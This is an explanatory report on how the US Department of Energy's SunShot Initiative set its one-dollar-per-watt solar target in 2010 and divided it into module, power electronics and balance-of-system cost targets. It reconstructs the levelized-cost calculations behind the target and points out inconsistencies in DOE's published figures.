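# How the SunShot Initiative set its one-dollar-per-watt solar target and divided it into component cost targets

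## Solar power's cost in 2010 and how it was measured

The SunShot Initiative was a US Department of Energy (DOE) program to cut the price of solar power systems by about 75% between 2010 and 2020. Its target for large solar plants was an installed price of one dollar per watt. DOE staff proposed that figure in August 2010, when such plants cost between three and four dollars per watt. They chose it because they estimated that solar power at that price could compete with wholesale electricity without additional subsidies. They allotted 50 cents of the dollar to the solar panels, 10 cents to the electronics that connect them to the grid, and 40 cents to everything else.

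*$1/W Photovoltaic Systems* (2010), a short staff paper from the U.S. Department of Energy, set the one-dollar-per-watt target and divided it into component cost targets. The paper is hard to follow for readers who don't know what a solar plant consists of or what a "watt" means in a price.

### The parts of a solar plant

The dollar target applied to photovoltaics (PV), in which a semiconductor, usually silicon, turns sunlight directly into electricity. SunShot had a separate price target for plants that use mirrors to heat a fluid and drive a turbine.

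The cell is the smallest working part of a PV plant. Manufacturers connect cells and seal them into a weatherproof module, which most people call a solar panel. Installers then mount modules on a common support to form an array.

Modules produce direct current (DC), which flows in one direction, but the grid carries alternating current (AC), which keeps reversing direction. A plant that feeds the grid therefore needs an inverter to convert DC to AC. Inverters and their related equipment are the "power electronics" in DOE's cost breakdown.

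Everything else the buyer pays for is the balance of system (BOS). It consists of hardware, such as racks and wiring, and soft costs, such as permits, design work, installation labor and the installer's overhead. The soft costs are considerable. According to DOE's white paper, a crew of 100 people took six months to install a 20-megawatt plant covering about 150 acres.

People in the field did not always divide a PV system into the same parts. The glossary of the U.S. Department of Energy's *SunShot Vision Study* (2012) describes a PV system as the array plus the balance of system (BOS), which implies that the inverter is part of BOS. The white paper counts the inverter separately. The U.S. Department of Energy's *2010 Solar Program Peer Review Report* (2010) records that outside experts reviewing DOE's solar program in May 2010 asked it to settle on a standard definition of "system". The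 dollar target follows the white paper's division, in which the module, the power electronics and BOS add up to the whole installed price.

### Watts and kilowatt-hours

A watt is a unit of power, the rate at which a device produces or uses energy. The solar industry rates modules in peak watts, which are their output under standard test conditions, usually 1,000 watts of sunlight per square meter at a specified temperature. A one-square-meter module that converts 15% of that light into electricity is therefore rated at 150 watts. It usually produces less because the sun is often low, behind clouds, or below the horizon.

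Dollars per watt ($/W) is a system's installed price divided by its peak watts. Unless it states otherwise, DOE's Vision Study gives PV prices in 2010 dollars per peak watt of direct current (DC). The white paper put losses in the power electronics at about 4% of the electricity generated, so a plant with 100 megawatts of modules could deliver at most about 96 megawatts to the grid, and its price would be about 4% higher per AC watt than per DC watt.

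Utilities, however, buy energy by the kilowatt-hour (kWh), which is 1,000 watts sustained for one hour. How many kilowatt-hours a plant yields per watt depends on its capacity factor, which is its actual yearly output as a share of what it would produce at its rated power for all 8,760 hours of the year. Capacity factor depends heavily on location. The Vision Study calculated that a module on a sun-tracking mount near Los Angeles generates about 23% more electricity than the same module near New York City, so if both installations cost the same per watt, the New York electricity costs more per kilowatt-hour.

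A design choice can also worsen one measure while improving the other. Mounts that follow the sun, for example, raise the price per watt but also raise the yearly output per watt. The installed price also omits the later expense of replacing inverters, which in 2010 lasted only 10 to 15 years. DOE wanted arrays to last at least 30 years, so the owner would have to replace the inverters at least once.

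### The levelized cost of energy

To compare a solar plant with a coal plant, or with the market price of electricity, analysts use the levelized cost of energy (LCOE). This is the lifetime cost of a power plant divided by the electricity it produces, or equivalently the lowest price per kilowatt-hour at which the plant breaks even. NLR's *LCOE Calculator*, from the laboratory that was until recently the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), uses a simple version. Solar plants burn no fuel, so with all running costs treated as a yearly sum the formula comes down to this:

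**LCOE = (installed price × annual charge rate + yearly operation and maintenance) ÷ yearly output**

The annual charge rate turns a one-time purchase into a yearly bill. NREL's *Equations and Variables in the ATB* defines it (under the name "fixed charge rate") as the revenue that the owner must collect from customers each year, per dollar invested, to pay the carrying charges on the investment. Its core is the same arithmetic that sets a mortgage payment. NLR's *Simple Levelized Cost of Energy (LCOE) Calculator Documentation* gives the formula for this core, the capital recovery factor, with an interest rate *i* and *n* yearly payments:

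**capital recovery factor = i(1 + i)ⁿ ÷ ((1 + i)ⁿ − 1)**

At 7% interest over 30 years, this comes to about 8.1%, so the owner pays about 8 cents a year for each dollar borrowed. NREL then multiplies by another factor to account for the project's finances.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose one kilowatt of solar capacity costs $2,000 to install, or $2.00/W. At an annual charge rate of 8%, the capital costs $160 a year. Operation and maintenance add $15, bringing the total to $175. With a capacity factor of 25%, the kilowatt produces 8,760 × 0.25 = 2,190 kWh a year. Dividing $175 by 2,190 kWh gives 8.0 cents per kWh. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

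| Case | Installed price | Annual charge rate | Capacity factor | LCOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $2.00/W | 8% | 25% | 8.0 cents/kWh |
| Cloudier site | $2.00/W | 8% | 20% | 10.0 cents/kWh |
| More expensive financing | $2.00/W | 10% | 25% | 9.8 cents/kWh |
| Half the price | $1.00/W | 8% | 25% | 4.3 cents/kWh |

The first three plants have the same price per watt, but the cost of their electricity differs by up to a quarter. Halving the price per watt cuts the LCOE by slightly less than half, because maintenance costs stay the same.

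DOE's analysts knew that the cost of solar electricity depended on location and financing. John Lushetsky, who managed the department's solar program, showed cost ranges for Phoenix, Kansas City and New York under cheaper and more expensive financing in his slides, *The Prospect for $1/Watt Electricity from Solar* (Lushetsky, 2010). The sources differ on how the $1/W target converts to a cost per kWh. The white paper's opening gives 5 to 6 cents, a table on its next page gives 3.8 cents, and Lushetsky's slides give 4.5 cents.

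### The starting point

The white paper put the installed price of utility-scale systems, meaning large plants on the ground that sell into the grid, at $8/W in 2004. It estimated a price of $3.40/W for 2010 and forecast bids below $3.50/W by the end of that year. By these figures, the price fell by more than half in six years, before SunShot was proposed.

DOE staff also expected the cost of solar power to keep falling. They forecast that the industry would reach DOE's existing goal of $2.20/W by 2016 without a new government program, so a new program would have to achieve the further reduction to $1.00/W. The staff thought that reductions much below $2.20/W were unlikely in the following four to eight years without "dramatically new ideas" and a lot of investment.

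| | 2004 | 2010 (estimate) | 2016 (existing goal and forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed price, utility scale | $8.00/W | $3.40/W | $2.20/W |
| Assumed capacity factor | – | 26% | 28% |
| LCOE | – | 13.9 cents/kWh | 8.6 cents/kWh |

These figures fit the simple formula quite well. In the 2010 column, operation and maintenance account for 1.3 of the 13.9 cents, which leaves 12.6 cents for capital. One watt at a 26% capacity factor produces about 2.28 kWh a year, so capital costs come to about 29 cents a year on a purchase of $3.40, an annual charge rate of roughly 8.5%. The rate in the 2016 column is nearly the same. Between the two columns, the price per watt falls by 35% and the LCOE by 38%. The LCOE falls further because maintenance is cheaper and plants in 2016 are assumed to produce more electricity per watt.

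The $3.40/W figure deserves some caution because it was estimated before 2010 ended and described systems with crystalline silicon modules. The Vision Study later used a 2010 benchmark of $4.00/W for utility-scale systems, as did Energy Secretary Steven Chu in a June 2012 talk, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energizing American Competitiveness in Solar Technologies* (2012). Going from $4.00 to $1.00 is a 75% reduction, the figure DOE advertised, while going from $3.40 to $1.00 is a reduction of about 71%. The department's 2010 figures for rooftop systems were even less consistent. The Vision Study lists $5.00/W for commercial roofs and $6.00/W for homes, while Chu's slides, four months later, list about $5.50 and $6.50.

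### From the workshop to the launch

The white paper carried the names of two parts of DOE: the Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy, which housed the Solar Energy Technologies Program that Lushetsky ran, and the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), the agency for high-risk energy research. Chu, a physicist and Nobel laureate, oversaw both.

At the solar program's annual review on May 24–27, 2010, outside reviewers urged it to coordinate its PV and grid integration work more closely, with a focus on lowering the cost of whole systems. They also thought it spent nearly all its effort on commercializing existing technology, even though an entirely new solar technology might eventually prevail.

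The white paper was background reading for the workshop "$1/W Systems: A Grand Challenge for Electricity from Solar", held in Washington on August 10–11, 2010. A disclaimer on the paper's first page states that it is meant to help discussion and does not represent existing or proposed government policy. The $1/W target and its three-way split were therefore still a staff proposal, and the paper describes its analysis as preliminary. The goal was for industry to demonstrate $1/W systems by 2017.

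Six months after the proposal, on February 4, 2011, Chu presented the initiative in the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Pursues SunShot Initiative to Achieve Cost Competitive Solar Energy by 2020* (2011). The department's own history, *The SunShot Initiative*, treats that date as the launch. The name alludes to President Kennedy's "moon shot". The price target was still roughly $1/W for utility-scale plants, but the deadline had moved from 2017 to the end of the decade. DOE announced $27 million for nine projects on the same day. Within two weeks, Chu had asked Congress for $425 million for SunShot in the fiscal year 2012 budget request, according to the trade report *SunShot initiative targets grid-parity PV by 2020* (2011).

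The Vision Study, the longest and most polished of these documents, came out in February 2012, a year after the launch and eighteen months after the workshop. It took the price targets as given, assumed that the industry would meet them by 2020, and modeled what would happen to the US electricity system afterwards. In a foreword, SunShot's director, Ramamoorthy Ramesh, described the purpose as finding an upper bound on the share of the electricity market that solar could capture at those prices.

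DOE had an earlier project, the Solar Vision Study, which held a workshop in October 2009, and some of the May 2010 reviewers had already read a version of it. The 2012 study probably grew out of that project, because an appendix credits the project's authors and reviewers. Some of the people involved, and perhaps some of the modeling, may therefore date from before the dollar target, but the published study, which assumes $1/W by 2020, came after it.

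## From the wholesale price of electricity to one dollar per watt

To turn an electricity price into a dollars-per-watt target, an analyst has to run the levelized cost calculation backward, starting with the price solar electricity must match and solving for the installed price at which a plant would break even.

DOE's Vision Study describes the target as the price at which solar would compete without subsidies. The documents from 2010 to 2012 give several versions of the inputs and the answer, but they don't show the steps in between. Lushetsky referred the workshop audience to a separate document, then still in preparation, for the full list of assumptions behind DOE's cost targets. The calculations below are therefore this report's reconstruction from DOE's inputs.

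### The price that solar had to match

In the white paper, U.S. Department of Energy staff compared $1/W solar with the wholesale rate of electricity "nearly everywhere in the US". The wholesale rate is what utilities pay for power before adding the cost of delivery. The staff also wrote that solar at this price would cost the same as coal-fired generation.

Lushetsky gave the national average wholesale rate as 5.72 cents per kWh. The slides also contain a forecast that unsubsidized solar power from the leading technologies would still cost over 50% more than that average, even at the sunniest sites.

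SunShot's director, Ramesh, described a stricter standard in *US*, an October 2011 interview in pv magazine. He said DOE had aimed at the lowest wholesale rates, about five cents, because "we might as well shoot for the best target". He put the average value of US electricity at around 12 cents, about twice Lushetsky's average, so he was probably thinking of the price that customers pay.

By 2012 the competitor was natural gas. In *SunShot Summit*, a talk from that June, Chu said he wanted solar to compete with gas at about $4 per million British thermal units (BTU), a price he expected to be stable. An efficient gas plant burns roughly 7,000 BTU per kWh, so its fuel would cost about 2.8 cents per kWh, before the cost of the plant itself. RenewEconomy's *Now US says solar PV to be cheaper than fossil fuels* reports a talk in which Chu put the full cost of gas power at around 5.5 cents per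 kWh and the goal for solar at 6.5 cents.

Most of these figures lie between five and six cents, but they are different kinds of standard. A solar plant that matches the average wholesale price is still too expensive to compete in regions where power is cheap, while one that matches the lowest price can compete almost everywhere. A standard tied to gas also changes with the price of gas. Scientific American's *SunShot* reports that Richard Newell, who ran the federal Energy Information Administration, told a March 2011 conference that gas had the lowest overall costs of any power source. The magazine noted that fracking had recently made gas cheap.

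David Mohler, the chief technology officer of the utility Duke Energy, told the same conference that the cost of bulk power was the wrong comparison for solar panels spread across a utility's territory, because their location has a value of its own. The value of solar electricity also depends on the time of day. According to DOE's Vision Study, the first solar plants produce the most when demand and prices are high, so their electricity is worth more than the average kilowatt-hour. This advantage shrinks as more plants come online and saturate those hours. By this reasoning, an average wholesale price is too strict a standard for the first solar plants and too lenient for later ones.

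DOE based its rooftop targets on the retail price of electricity, which is higher than the wholesale price, because rooftop solar competes with retail power. The Vision Study's targets were $1.25/W for commercial roofs and $1.50/W for homes. Recharge's *US DOE sets $0.03/kWh target for utility-scale PV in 2030* gives the corresponding electricity costs as 7 and 9 cents per kWh, compared with 6 cents for large plants.

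DOE staff had another reason to focus on US wholesale prices. The white paper's price comparison includes Japan, Germany and Italy, and the staff observed that manufacturers were concentrating on countries with expensive power and generous subsidies. Solar was already attractive there, and companies could make money with incremental improvements. The staff concluded that $1/W mattered more to the United States than to some of those countries, and that private investors were unlikely to pursue it on their own.

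### Running the calculation backward

Solved for the installed price, the formula for the levelized cost becomes:

**installed price = (electricity price × yearly output − yearly operation and maintenance) ÷ annual charge rate**

Most of the inputs come from the cost table in DOE's white paper. The table assumes a capacity factor of 28% in 2016. If the $1/W plant has the same capacity factor, each watt produces about 2.45 kWh a year. Maintenance costs 0.3 cents per kWh, or about 0.7 cents a year for each watt. Capital accounts for the other 3.5 of the 3.8 cents per kWh, or about 8.6 cents a year for each watt (3.5 × 2.45). Since each watt costs one dollar to build, the charge rate is about 8.6%, calculated the same way as the 2010 rate. The table's other columns and different rounding choices give rates from 8.4% to 8.8%.

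At Lushetsky's average wholesale price of 5.72 cents, a watt of solar capacity earns 2.45 × 5.72 = 14.0 cents a year. Subtracting maintenance leaves 13.3 cents, and dividing by 8.6% gives an installed price of $1.55/W.

Combining the average wholesale price with the white paper's table gives about $1.50/W. For the result to fall to $1.00/W, the plant has to sell its electricity for less, get less sun, or pay more for financing. The words "nearly everywhere" matter a lot because they include less sunny places. With a capacity factor of 18% instead of 28%, the same calculation gives $0.96/W.

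The condition that solar compete without subsidies matters just as much. Lushetsky expected large solar plants to be broadly competitive with wholesale power by 2015 if they received the 30% federal tax credit. Taking 30% off DOE's existing goal of $2.20/W leaves $1.54/W, almost exactly the break-even price for a sunny site. This estimate is crude because it ignores how the credit interacts with other taxes. Still, it suggests that DOE's existing program was on course to make subsidized solar competitive, and that SunShot's extra $1.20/W of reductions had to make up for the absence of the subsidy and make solar competitive in less sunny parts of the country.

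In the same formula, the break-even price of solar depends on the price of gas. At 7,000 BTU per kWh, each extra dollar per million BTU adds 0.7 cents per kWh to the cost of gas power. For a solar plant with a capacity factor of 23%, that raises the break-even price by about 16 cents per watt. The Vision Study assumed in its modeling that gas prices would rise by about 50% by 2030. With that increase, a solar plant could cost noticeably more than $1/W and still compete. If gas prices had fallen instead, even $1/W would have been too expensive in some places.

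### Four conversions of the same dollar

DOE gave conflicting figures for the cost of electricity at $1/W, ranging from 3.8 cents per kWh in the white paper's table to roughly 6 cents in the launch announcement. Solar electricity would cost a third less than Lushetsky's average wholesale price at 3.8 cents, but slightly more at 6 cents.

The installed price is the same in every case, so the difference in cost must come from maintenance, financing or yearly output. Maintenance can't explain it, because a plant would have to spend about $60 per kilowatt on it every year, around eight times what the table implies, to raise the cost from 3.8 to 6 cents. The next table shows what value financing or yearly output would need if the other stayed at the white paper's level.

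| Where the figure appears | Cost of electricity at $1/W | Capacity factor needed, with an 8.6% charge rate | Charge rate needed, with a 28% capacity factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| White paper, cost table | 3.8 cents/kWh | 28% | 8.6% |
| Lushetsky | 4.5 cents/kWh | 24% | 10.3% |
| White paper, introduction (low end) | 5 cents/kWh | 21% | 11.5% |
| Launch announcement | 6 cents/kWh | 18% | 14.0% |

Financing alone could explain Lushetsky's 4.5 cents, but probably not the 6 cents. Lushetsky's two financing cases assumed after-tax costs of capital of 8.2% and 9.9%. (The cost of capital is the blended return that lenders and shareholders require.) Over 30 years, the capital recovery factor converts these to yearly charges of about 9.1% and 10.5%. Taxes would add something, but 14% is well above both.

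Sunshine better explains the higher figures, and the white paper contains some evidence for this. An appendix models the US electricity system in 2030 with solar at $1/W. There, 389 gigawatts of solar capacity produce 654 billion kWh a year, an average capacity factor of only 19%. At the 8.6% charge rate, that gives 5.6 cents per kWh, in the middle of the introduction's range of 5 to 6 cents. That range may therefore apply to the whole country, including rooftops, while the 3.8 cents applies to one good site.

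A second check, using DOE's Vision Study, supports the same conclusion. The study calculated that a $4.00/W plant in 2010 produced unsubsidized electricity at about 18 cents per kWh in Phoenix and 24 cents in New York. Cutting the price to $1.00/W should divide both by about four, giving 4.5 cents in Phoenix, which is Lushetsky's figure, and 6 cents in New York, which is the launch figure. The study assumed that maintenance costs would fall by slightly less than three quarters, but it also assumed better inverters and wiring, and the two effects roughly cancel. The match could be partly coincidence, since the study came out eighteen months after the slides. But Lushetsky's cost ranges covered the same two cities, and his slide giving the 4.5-cent figure refers to optimal solar resources.

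Most likely, 4.5 cents is the cost at a very sunny site, 6 cents is the cost at a cloudy one, and 3.8 cents is the cost at a very sunny site with cheaper financing. The type of mount may also have contributed to the differences. According to a footnote in the Vision Study, the official $1/W target was for plants with fixed mounts, which yield less electricity per watt than sun-tracking plants. The study nevertheless modeled sun-tracking plants at $1/W. Those plants averaged a capacity factor of 23%, so 28% looks high for a fixed mount.

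The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) settled on the higher end. Its slides for the 2012 SunShot summit again used 5 to 6 cents, as part of the initiative's "fundamental premise". Its fact sheet on the Vision Study and its history of SunShot both give roughly 6 cents. The higher figure was the more cautious choice, because a cost that holds in New York also holds in Arizona.

### How much location and financing matter

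The next table gives the installed price at which a plant would match Lushetsky's 5.72 cents under both of Lushetsky's financing cases. It leaves out taxes, and including them would probably lower every entry somewhat.

| Capacity factor | Break-even price, 8.2% cost of capital | Break-even price, 9.9% cost of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 28% (white paper's cost table) | $1.47/W | $1.26/W |
| 23% (average large plant in the Vision Study's models) | $1.19/W | $1.03/W |
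| 18% (implied by 6 cents/kWh) | $0.91/W | $0.79/W |

More expensive financing lowers the break-even price by 14%, and moving from the sunniest case to the cloudiest lowers it by 38%. Research on panels and inverters can't change how much sunlight a site gets, but financing costs can fall, which makes electricity cheaper at the same price per watt. A later U.S. Department of Energy summary of research on solar finance held the installed price at the SunShot level and found that new forms of financing could still reduce the cost per kilowatt-hour.

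### A result or a round number

The break-even prices in the table run from $0.79 to $1.47. A dollar is a reasonable choice from that range and is very close to the price for an average site with expensive financing, but $0.90 or $1.20 would also have been reasonable. The calculation shows little more than that the target had to be around a dollar.

DOE staff appear to have picked the round number first and then fitted the details to it. The white paper contains two slightly different sets of component costs, and both add up to exactly $1.00. The number was also already familiar in the field. *Solar Research at ORNL* (Duty 2010), a set of slides from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, lists "less than $1" per peak watt among the goals of the Solar America Initiative, an earlier DOE program that aimed for less than 7 cents per kWh by 2015. That goal was apparently for modules alone, because the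 slides pair it with manufacturing cost per square meter and module efficiency. If so, SunShot applied a well-known module target to the whole plant.

DOE's leaders did not consider the last few cents crucial either. Ramesh told pv magazine that if the price fell only to $1.20 per watt by 2020 but the country had installed 200 gigawatts of solar and gained five to ten very successful companies, everyone would call it a success. At a 23% capacity factor and the white paper's charge rate, a $1.20/W plant would still produce electricity at about 5.5 cents per kWh, below Lushetsky's average.

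DOE's analysts later found a better argument for going as low as a dollar. When they modeled smaller price cuts for the Vision Study, they found a threshold below which solar deployment grew disproportionately as the price fell. That is a good reason not to stop at $2.00, but the finding appeared in 2012, so it can't be the source of the one-dollar target.

The target was still not arbitrary. The $2.20/W that DOE already expected by 2016 is far above every entry in the table, so anyone who accepted that solar had to compete without subsidies would have concluded that the existing goal was much too weak. The round number was also easy to remember.

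### From 2017 to 2020

DOE staff chose the white paper's 2017 deadline so that reaching $1/W would be clearly ahead of the industry's own trend and early enough to contribute to the Obama administration's goal of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 80% by 2050.

The white paper also defines success in 2017. Developers would have to demonstrate all key components and installation methods in systems of at least 5 megawatts, a quarter the size of the staff's 20-megawatt benchmark plant. Manufacturers would need initial production orders for equipment capable of delivering $1/W systems that year. The systems could be installed on the ground or on buildings, but they would have to produce grid-compatible electricity and meet all applicable safety and environmental standards.

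The components also had to be recyclable, and the systems had to use earth-abundant materials, meaning elements common enough for production on a huge scale. Without enough raw material, a technology could reach $1/W and still be unable to supply much of the country's electricity. Cadmium telluride, the leading alternative to silicon, contains tellurium, which is rare. The Vision Study later calculated that the world's 2010 tellurium supply was enough for only 6 to 8 gigawatts of panels a year with the technology of the time, and it projected that the United States alone would install up to 27 gigawatts a year by 2030.

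This definition is easier to meet than a market price of $1/W in that a single demonstration with some orders behind it would have been enough, even if most buyers were still paying twice as much. It is harder in that a cheap plant made of scarce or unrecyclable materials would have failed. The February 2011 launch announcement gives only a price, the matching cost of electricity and a deadline. DOE's funding still reflected the concern about materials. According to Scientific American, one of the first SunShot projects was an effort by the company Solexant to make thin-film cells from materials that were neither toxic nor rare.

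Minh Le, a later director of SunShot, told VX News that Chu challenged the department to work out what it would take for solar to be widely deployed, and that the staff made $1/W by 2017 their goal. "Industry leaders told us we were crazy," Le said, so DOE relaxed the deadline to 2020.

Le was speaking after the price had already fallen below a dollar, so hindsight may have shaped the account, but it fits the timing of events. The August 2010 workshop was held to get reactions from outside the department, and the date had moved by February. The industry also had reason for its doubts, since Lushetsky's own slides included a warning that silicon modules might not reach 50 cents per watt until 2030.

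The change was less clear-cut than Le's account suggests. The white paper's model of the electricity system already assumed that solar would reach $1/W in 2020, so DOE staff were using the later date before the workshop. Officials were also still using the earlier date after the launch. In March 2011 Arun Majumdar, the head of ARPA-E, described the goal as $1/W "in the next six years", according to Scientific American. In October, Ramesh told pv magazine that large plants might well cost $1.00 to $1.20 per watt by 2017 if the other components became cheaper along with the modules.

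Reaching $1/W even by 2020 was ambitious by the forecasts of the time. Le told VX News that without SunShot, DOE had expected the price to reach that level in 2025 at the earliest. The Vision Study's reference scenario, which assumed moderate progress, put the price of large plants at $2.51/W in 2020 and still at $2.03/W in 2050.

### The baseline behind 75%

DOE advertised a cut of about 75%, which fits the Vision Study's $4.00/W benchmark better than the white paper's $3.40/W. A 75% cut from $3.40/W would have put the target at $0.85/W.

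The $4.00 benchmark is a rounded estimate for a typical plant with monocrystalline silicon modules. The study also reports an average price of about $3.80 in late 2010, which would require a 74% reduction to reach $1.00, and a price of about $3.00 for the best plants, which would require 67%. DOE's launch announcement, a year before the study came out, gave the reduction as "about 75%" and named no starting price, so DOE may have started from $3.80 and rounded up.

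Most of the gap between $3.40 and $4.00 seems to come from the balance of system. The white paper put it at $1.48/W and the Vision Study at about $2.00/W. The module estimates were closer, at $1.70 and about $2.00. (The study's rounded parts add up to slightly more than its $4.00 total.)

DOE probably set its later rooftop targets by applying the 75% reduction to the 2010 benchmarks and then checking that the results were low enough to compete with retail electricity prices. In the white paper's model, commercial roofs and newly built homes reached the same $1/W as large plants, and existing homes reached $1.40/W. By 2012 the targets were $1.25/W for commercial roofs and $1.50/W for homes, exactly a quarter of the Vision Study's 2010 benchmarks. The Vision Study justifies each target by the electricity prices in its own market, but three separate break-even calculations would be unlikely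 to produce the same percentage reduction.

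## How the dollar was divided into 50, 10 and 40 cents

U.S. Department of Energy staff didn't explain how they arrived at the three component targets. The introduction to their white paper attributes the targets only to preliminary analysis. The paper's tables contain enough numbers to reconstruct that analysis, and the staff seem to have taken their 2016 cost forecast for each part of a plant, reduced every cost by the same factor so that the total came to a dollar per watt, and rounded the results.

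### Scaling down the 2016 forecast

The forecast for 2016 was $2.20/W, so reaching $1.00 means dividing everything by 2.2.

| | 2016 forecast | Divided by 2.2 | Rounded to the nearest 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module | $1.05 | 47.7 cents | 50 cents |
| Power electronics | $0.18 | 8.2 cents | 10 cents |
| BOS | $0.97 | 44.1 cents | 40 cents |
| Total | $2.20 | 100 cents | 100 cents |

On its own, this match could be a coincidence, because many rules would give figures near 50, 10 and 40. Stronger evidence comes from the white paper's appendices, which still contain the unrounded figures. One appendix puts the required cost of power electronics at "about 8 cents/watt" and that of BOS at about 44 cents. It cites the paper's first table for the 44 cents, but that table has 40. Another appendix discusses how to divide "this 48 cents" among the costs of making a module, although no earlier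 passage mentions 48 cents. Most likely, an early draft of the table had 48, 8 and 44, someone rounded the numbers, and nobody updated all of the appendices.

The leftover figures of 48, 8 and 44 cents also indicate that the staff scaled down the 2016 cost forecast. Scaling down the 2010 estimates would have given 50, 6 and 44 cents.

Rounding took about 4 cents from BOS and added roughly 2 cents each to the module and the power electronics. The module's allowance grew by only 5%, but the allowance for power electronics grew by 22% and the one for BOS shrank by 9%. As a result, the published targets require cuts from the 2016 forecast of 52% for the module, 44% for power electronics and 59% for BOS, instead of 55% for each. The staff probably wanted numbers that people would remember, and nothing in the paper suggests that they considered BOS the easiest part to cut.

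### The same rule one level down

The staff also divided the module's allowance among the manufacturer's capital, materials, labor and profit margin. The white paper's Appendix F assumes a breakdown "following the proportions projected for a typical c-Si [crystalline silicon] module in 2016." This is the closest the paper comes to confirming that the whole dollar was split proportionally.

The paper contains two versions of the module cost breakdown, one dividing 48 cents and the other 50. They appear nine pages apart, surrounded by nearly the same text.

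| | 2016 forecast | Version that divides 48 cents | Version that divides 50 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 20 cents | 9 cents | 10 cents |
| Materials | 49 cents | 22 cents | 23 cents |
| Labor | 12 cents | 5 cents | 6 cents |
| Margin | 24 cents | 11 cents | 11 cents |
| Total | 105 cents | 48 cents | 50 cents |

Dividing the forecast by 2.2 gives every part of the 48-cent version, and dividing it by 2.1 gives every part of the 50-cent one. (The parts of the 48-cent version add up to 47 because of rounding.) So someone evidently recalculated the module's costs after the target rose to 50 cents and left the old calculation in the paper.

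Nobody seems to have done the same for BOS. Its breakdown allows 17 cents for mounting, wiring and other hardware, 19 cents for installation labor and overhead, and 8 cents for permitting, design and management. These are the 2016 forecasts of 38, 41 and 18 cents divided by 2.2 and rounded to the nearest cent. The allowances add up to 44 cents, 4 cents more than the BOS target. Scaled down proportionally to fit within 40 cents, they would be about 16, 17 and 7 cents. For power electronics, the staff listed the 2010 costs of five parts, such as circuit boards and the enclosure, but didn't set a target for each.

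DOE then turned some of these allowances into specifications for factories. If a manufacturer writes off a factory over seven years, 10 cents of capital cost per watt pays for a factory costing 70 cents per watt of annual output. Under the earlier 48-cent version, the factory could cost only 63 cents per watt. Lushetsky calculated that 6 cents of labor per watt would let a factory producing 100 megawatts a year employ 120 people at $50,000 each. The earlier version allowed 5 cents, enough for 100 people. Rounding 48 cents up to 50 therefore raised the permitted workforce by a fifth, so these staffing figures are far more precise than the method can support.

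The rule also makes more sense for some of these costs than for others. A margin is usually a percentage of the price, so it's reasonable to expect it to shrink with the price. But there's no similar reason for the cost of glass and silicon to fall by the same percentage as the cost of labor.

### Dollars per square meter

Manufacturers buy glass, frames and backing sheets by area, so the staff also expressed the allowances in dollars per square meter. The cost per square meter is the cost per watt times the number of watts a square meter of module produces, which depends on the module's efficiency. Under the 1,000 watts of light per square meter used to rate modules, a square meter produces 250 watts at 25% efficiency and 290 watts at 29%.

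The white paper assumed an efficiency of 29%, which it described as extremely ambitious because that is the theoretical limit for silicon. At that efficiency, the 23-cent materials allowance comes to $68 per square meter. Lushetsky's slides list the same $68, but with a footnote giving the assumed efficiency as 25%. The footnote must be wrong, because at 25% the allowance would be only about $58.

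The white paper isn't consistent on this point either. It requires an efficiency of at least 25%, and a later appendix converts the 50-cent module target to $125 per square meter, which is correct for 25%. At 29%, the whole module could cost $145 per square meter.

The module's efficiency affects how hard the materials target is to meet. DOE's forecast module for 2016 was 17.4% efficient and used 49 cents of materials per watt, or about $85 per square meter. To meet the target, manufacturers would have to cut the cost of materials per square meter by about a fifth with a 29% module, or by nearly a third with a 25% module. A workshop participant who relied on the footnote in the slides would have underestimated the cut required.

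### The 2010 figures that don't agree

The staff were less careful with their estimates for 2010. In one of the white paper's two module tables, the parts for 2010 add up to $2.41, but the listed total is $1.70. Lushetsky's slides contain the same error. In the other table, the parts do add up to $1.70, but labor costs rise from 9 to 12 cents by 2016 while the module price falls by 38%, so the two columns may come from different models.

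The paper gives the 2010 BOS figure as $1.48 in the main table and $2.20 in the BOS breakdown, while the items in a detailed list add up to $1.29. The 19-cent difference between the main table and the list equals the list's entry for installer overhead, so the main table may count overhead twice.

Installation labor also varies, costing 38 cents per watt in the detailed list but 10 to 15 cents in the text about the 20-megawatt benchmark plant. Different wages could explain this. A hundred people working for six months put in about 104,000 hours. One of the paper's footnotes gives the average cost of an electrician as $72.85 an hour, which would bring their labor to 38 cents per watt. For the same hours, the lower range implies wages of about $19 to $29 an hour.

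These errors probably didn't affect the component targets, because the staff scaled down the 2016 column, where the parts add up correctly. But they affect how large the required improvement looks. Reducing BOS to 40 cents is a 69% cut from $1.29, but an 82% cut from $2.20.

### What an equal percentage cut assumes

A proportional split requires the same percentage cut in the cost of every part of the system, however hard that cut would be. A part with a high forecast cost therefore gets a large allowance, even if its cost would be easy to reduce. This rule is reasonable if every part is about equally hard to improve, or if nobody knows which parts are harder.

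DOE's version took some account of difficulty because it started from a forecast rather than current prices. Between 2010 and 2016, the staff expected the price of modules to fall by 38%, BOS by 34% and power electronics by only 18%. Power electronics therefore made up a larger share of the forecast 2016 cost and got a larger allowance than the 2010 shares would have given it.

The forecast was open to question, since $2.20/W was also DOE's existing goal for 2016. A year earlier, in the spring of 2009, DOE had asked outside solar experts about nearly the same goal. *2009 Technical Risk and Uncertainty Analysis* (McVeigh, Lausten and colleagues, 2010) combined their probability estimates, which gave a chance of between 10% and 15% that large plants would cost $2.20/W or less by 2015 with DOE's planned funding.

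Prices soon fell faster than these experts expected. Their median forecast for 2010 was about $4.45/W with planned funding, while DOE's estimate a year later was $3.40. But a proportional split depends only on each part's share of the cost, and the survey's shares were almost the same as those in DOE's forecast. With planned funding, the median forecasts for 2020 were $1.16 for the module, $0.22 for the inverter and $2.42 for the whole system. Scaled down to a dollar, these give 48 cents for the module, 9 for the inverter and roughly 43 for the rest. So even if DOE's forecast was too optimistic, the survey's more pessimistic one would have led to nearly the same targets.

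More seriously, the rule treats the parts as independent, although the white paper's own analysis shows that they aren't. If modules were twice as efficient, the same racks and installation crew could provide twice as much power, so a more efficient module also lowers BOS costs per watt. Suppose a manufacturer developed a module that cost 55 cents per watt but was so efficient that BOS fell to 35 cents. With power electronics at 10 cents, the plant would cost a dollar per watt, but the module would miss its 50-cent target.

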